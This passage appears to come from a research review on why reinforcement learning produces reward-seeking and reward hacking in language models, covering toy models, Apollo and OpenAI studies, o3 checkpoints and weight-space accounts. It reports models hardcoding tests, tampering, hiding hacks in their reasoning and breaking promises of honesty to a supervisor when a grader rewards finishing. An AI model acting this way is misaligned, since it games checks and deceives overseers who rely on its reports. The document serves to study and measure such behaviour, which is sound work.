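The mechanism would explain why sibling models settle on different exploits that earn equal reward. It would also explain why models trained with the same recipe differed so much in whether their reasoning hid the hacks, since the grader never scored the reasoning. Geodesic proposes testing the mechanism directly by using supervised examples to teach a model a harmless trait, such as calling bugs "goblins", in varying shares of its rollouts, and then training it on tasks where the trait doesn't affect the reward. If the trait's final share didn't depend on its starting share, the prediction would be wrong.

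Chance had an extreme effect in a small project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026). Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO 60 times, letting the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The runs used two versions of the rating question, and runs with the same version differed only in random seed. Yet the trained models took on different identities and styles, from claiming human feelings to writing strings of hyphenated nonsense. The differences are probably larger than they would be with an ordinary grader, because the reward changes as the model drifts. Chance seems to matter less when one behavior clearly earns the most reward. For example, Wu and Tang's models went through the same phases of tampering in all five seeds.

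### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training may also amplify a way of thinking, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model is reward-seeking but not hacking if it considers hardcoding the test answers, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. A game-playing agent that spins a boat in circles for points is hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader.

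*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines when training would favor reward-seeking. Its toy model divides rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that use task-specific skills. Each approach has a success rate in each environment, and using it raises that rate there and in similar environments. The post assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help the other.

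With a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more successful and the specific skills don't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake them. Adding environments usually favors reward-seeking if it carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. In the simulations, this relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

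Training on more environments can favor reasoning about the grader over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rollouts, split evenly across environments, and the model reasons about the grader in 1% of them. With 10 environments, the model can practice each trick in up to 990 rollouts, while it practices reasoning about the grader in 100 rollouts across all environments. With 1,000 environments, it can practice each trick in at most 10 rollouts, but it still practices reasoning about the grader in 100. This assumes that practice in one environment carries over completely to the others. If only a tenth of it did, the two would be about even with 1,000 environments.

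Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Fixing compute matters because developers usually add tasks and training steps together. Cursor's 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, for example, can't test the prediction, since it also created more leftovers for the model to exploit.

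The prediction could help explain why R1-Zero cheated on an agent benchmark even though it had no tools in training, because a habit of trying to pass the check could carry over from math problems to tasks with files. But DeepSeek trained V3 on a wider range of tasks, and V3 hardly cheated. This comparison doesn't support the prediction, but the two models differed in too many other ways for it to refute the prediction.

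One commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that its toy model doesn't penalize reasoning about reward. The post does leave out length penalties, and with one, a model might lose reward by thinking about its grader on tasks it could solve directly. A proper test of the theory would train copies of one checkpoint on different numbers of environments, with the same total compute and tasks of similar difficulty. The theory would be wrong if reward-seeking didn't increase with the number of environments, even where it helped the model succeed and transferred well between them.

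### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to complete the task behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. To distinguish them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader by fine-tuning two copies on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction of what the grader rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is.

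A single set of documents wouldn't be enough. As OpenAI explains in a post about the study, if a model reads that graders like a certain coding style, it might use that style because it assumes users like it too, or because the documents brought the style to mind.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

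| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the change across checkpoints was comparatively small. The whole trend is therefore unlikely to come from later checkpoints learning the documents better.

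Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Agents built on the same model but with different histories of reward hacking can therefore respond differently to any grader, even on tasks with nothing to exploit.

The o3 results support the idea that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they don't test whether variety is the cause, because all the checkpoints come from one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the increase with Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found none. This course project used a different model and different training tasks, so it doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any run with checkable rewards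 produces a reward-seeker.

### Small changes in the weights

These theories all describe behavior, but training acts on weights. Reinforcement learning often leaves a model's weights close to those of its base model, so it may seem odd that models trained from the same base behave so differently.

A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million, and the adapter can shift the layer's output along at most eight directions. Soubki and colleagues trained their models with such adapters, and some came to follow almost every wrong suggestion. Changes along a limited number of directions can therefore be enough to produce this behavior, though training without an adapter may use more.

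*Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that the weights of a pretrained model are densely surrounded by other weight settings that do well at different tasks. Its method, RandOpt, makes random changes to the weights, checks which versions perform well and combines their predictions. If this is right, two models trained from the same base can both stay close to it and still specialize in different things.

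Behavior can also depend on a few decisions. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token rollout determines whether the model takes the shortcut or does the work honestly, and training raises the shortcut's probability from 1% to 50% without changing anything else. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99), or about 1.6. Averaged over the rollout, that is 0.0016 per token, less than a tenth of the 0.019 that Huan and colleagues measured on instruction-following prompts for a model whose instruction-following score hardly changed. A small change in the chance of stopping can likewise make an agent much more persistent. An agent with a 20% chance of stopping after each turn works for five turns on average, and lowering that chance to 10% raises the average to ten.

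Reward hacking may even be separable from the rest of what a model learns. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) confined the updates from detected hacks to a designated set of parameters, then removed those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including ones the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended tasks. But the method forces this separation during training, so ordinary recipes may mix hacking with the other things a model learns.

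Researchers could test the low-dimensional account on released models trained from the same base. They would take the difference in weights between a model that reward hacks and one that doesn't, then add only the few largest directions of that difference to the second model. If that model began to hack, a small part of the weight change would be enough to explain the difference in behavior. The account would be wrong for that pair if the model didn't hack until nearly the whole difference had been added.
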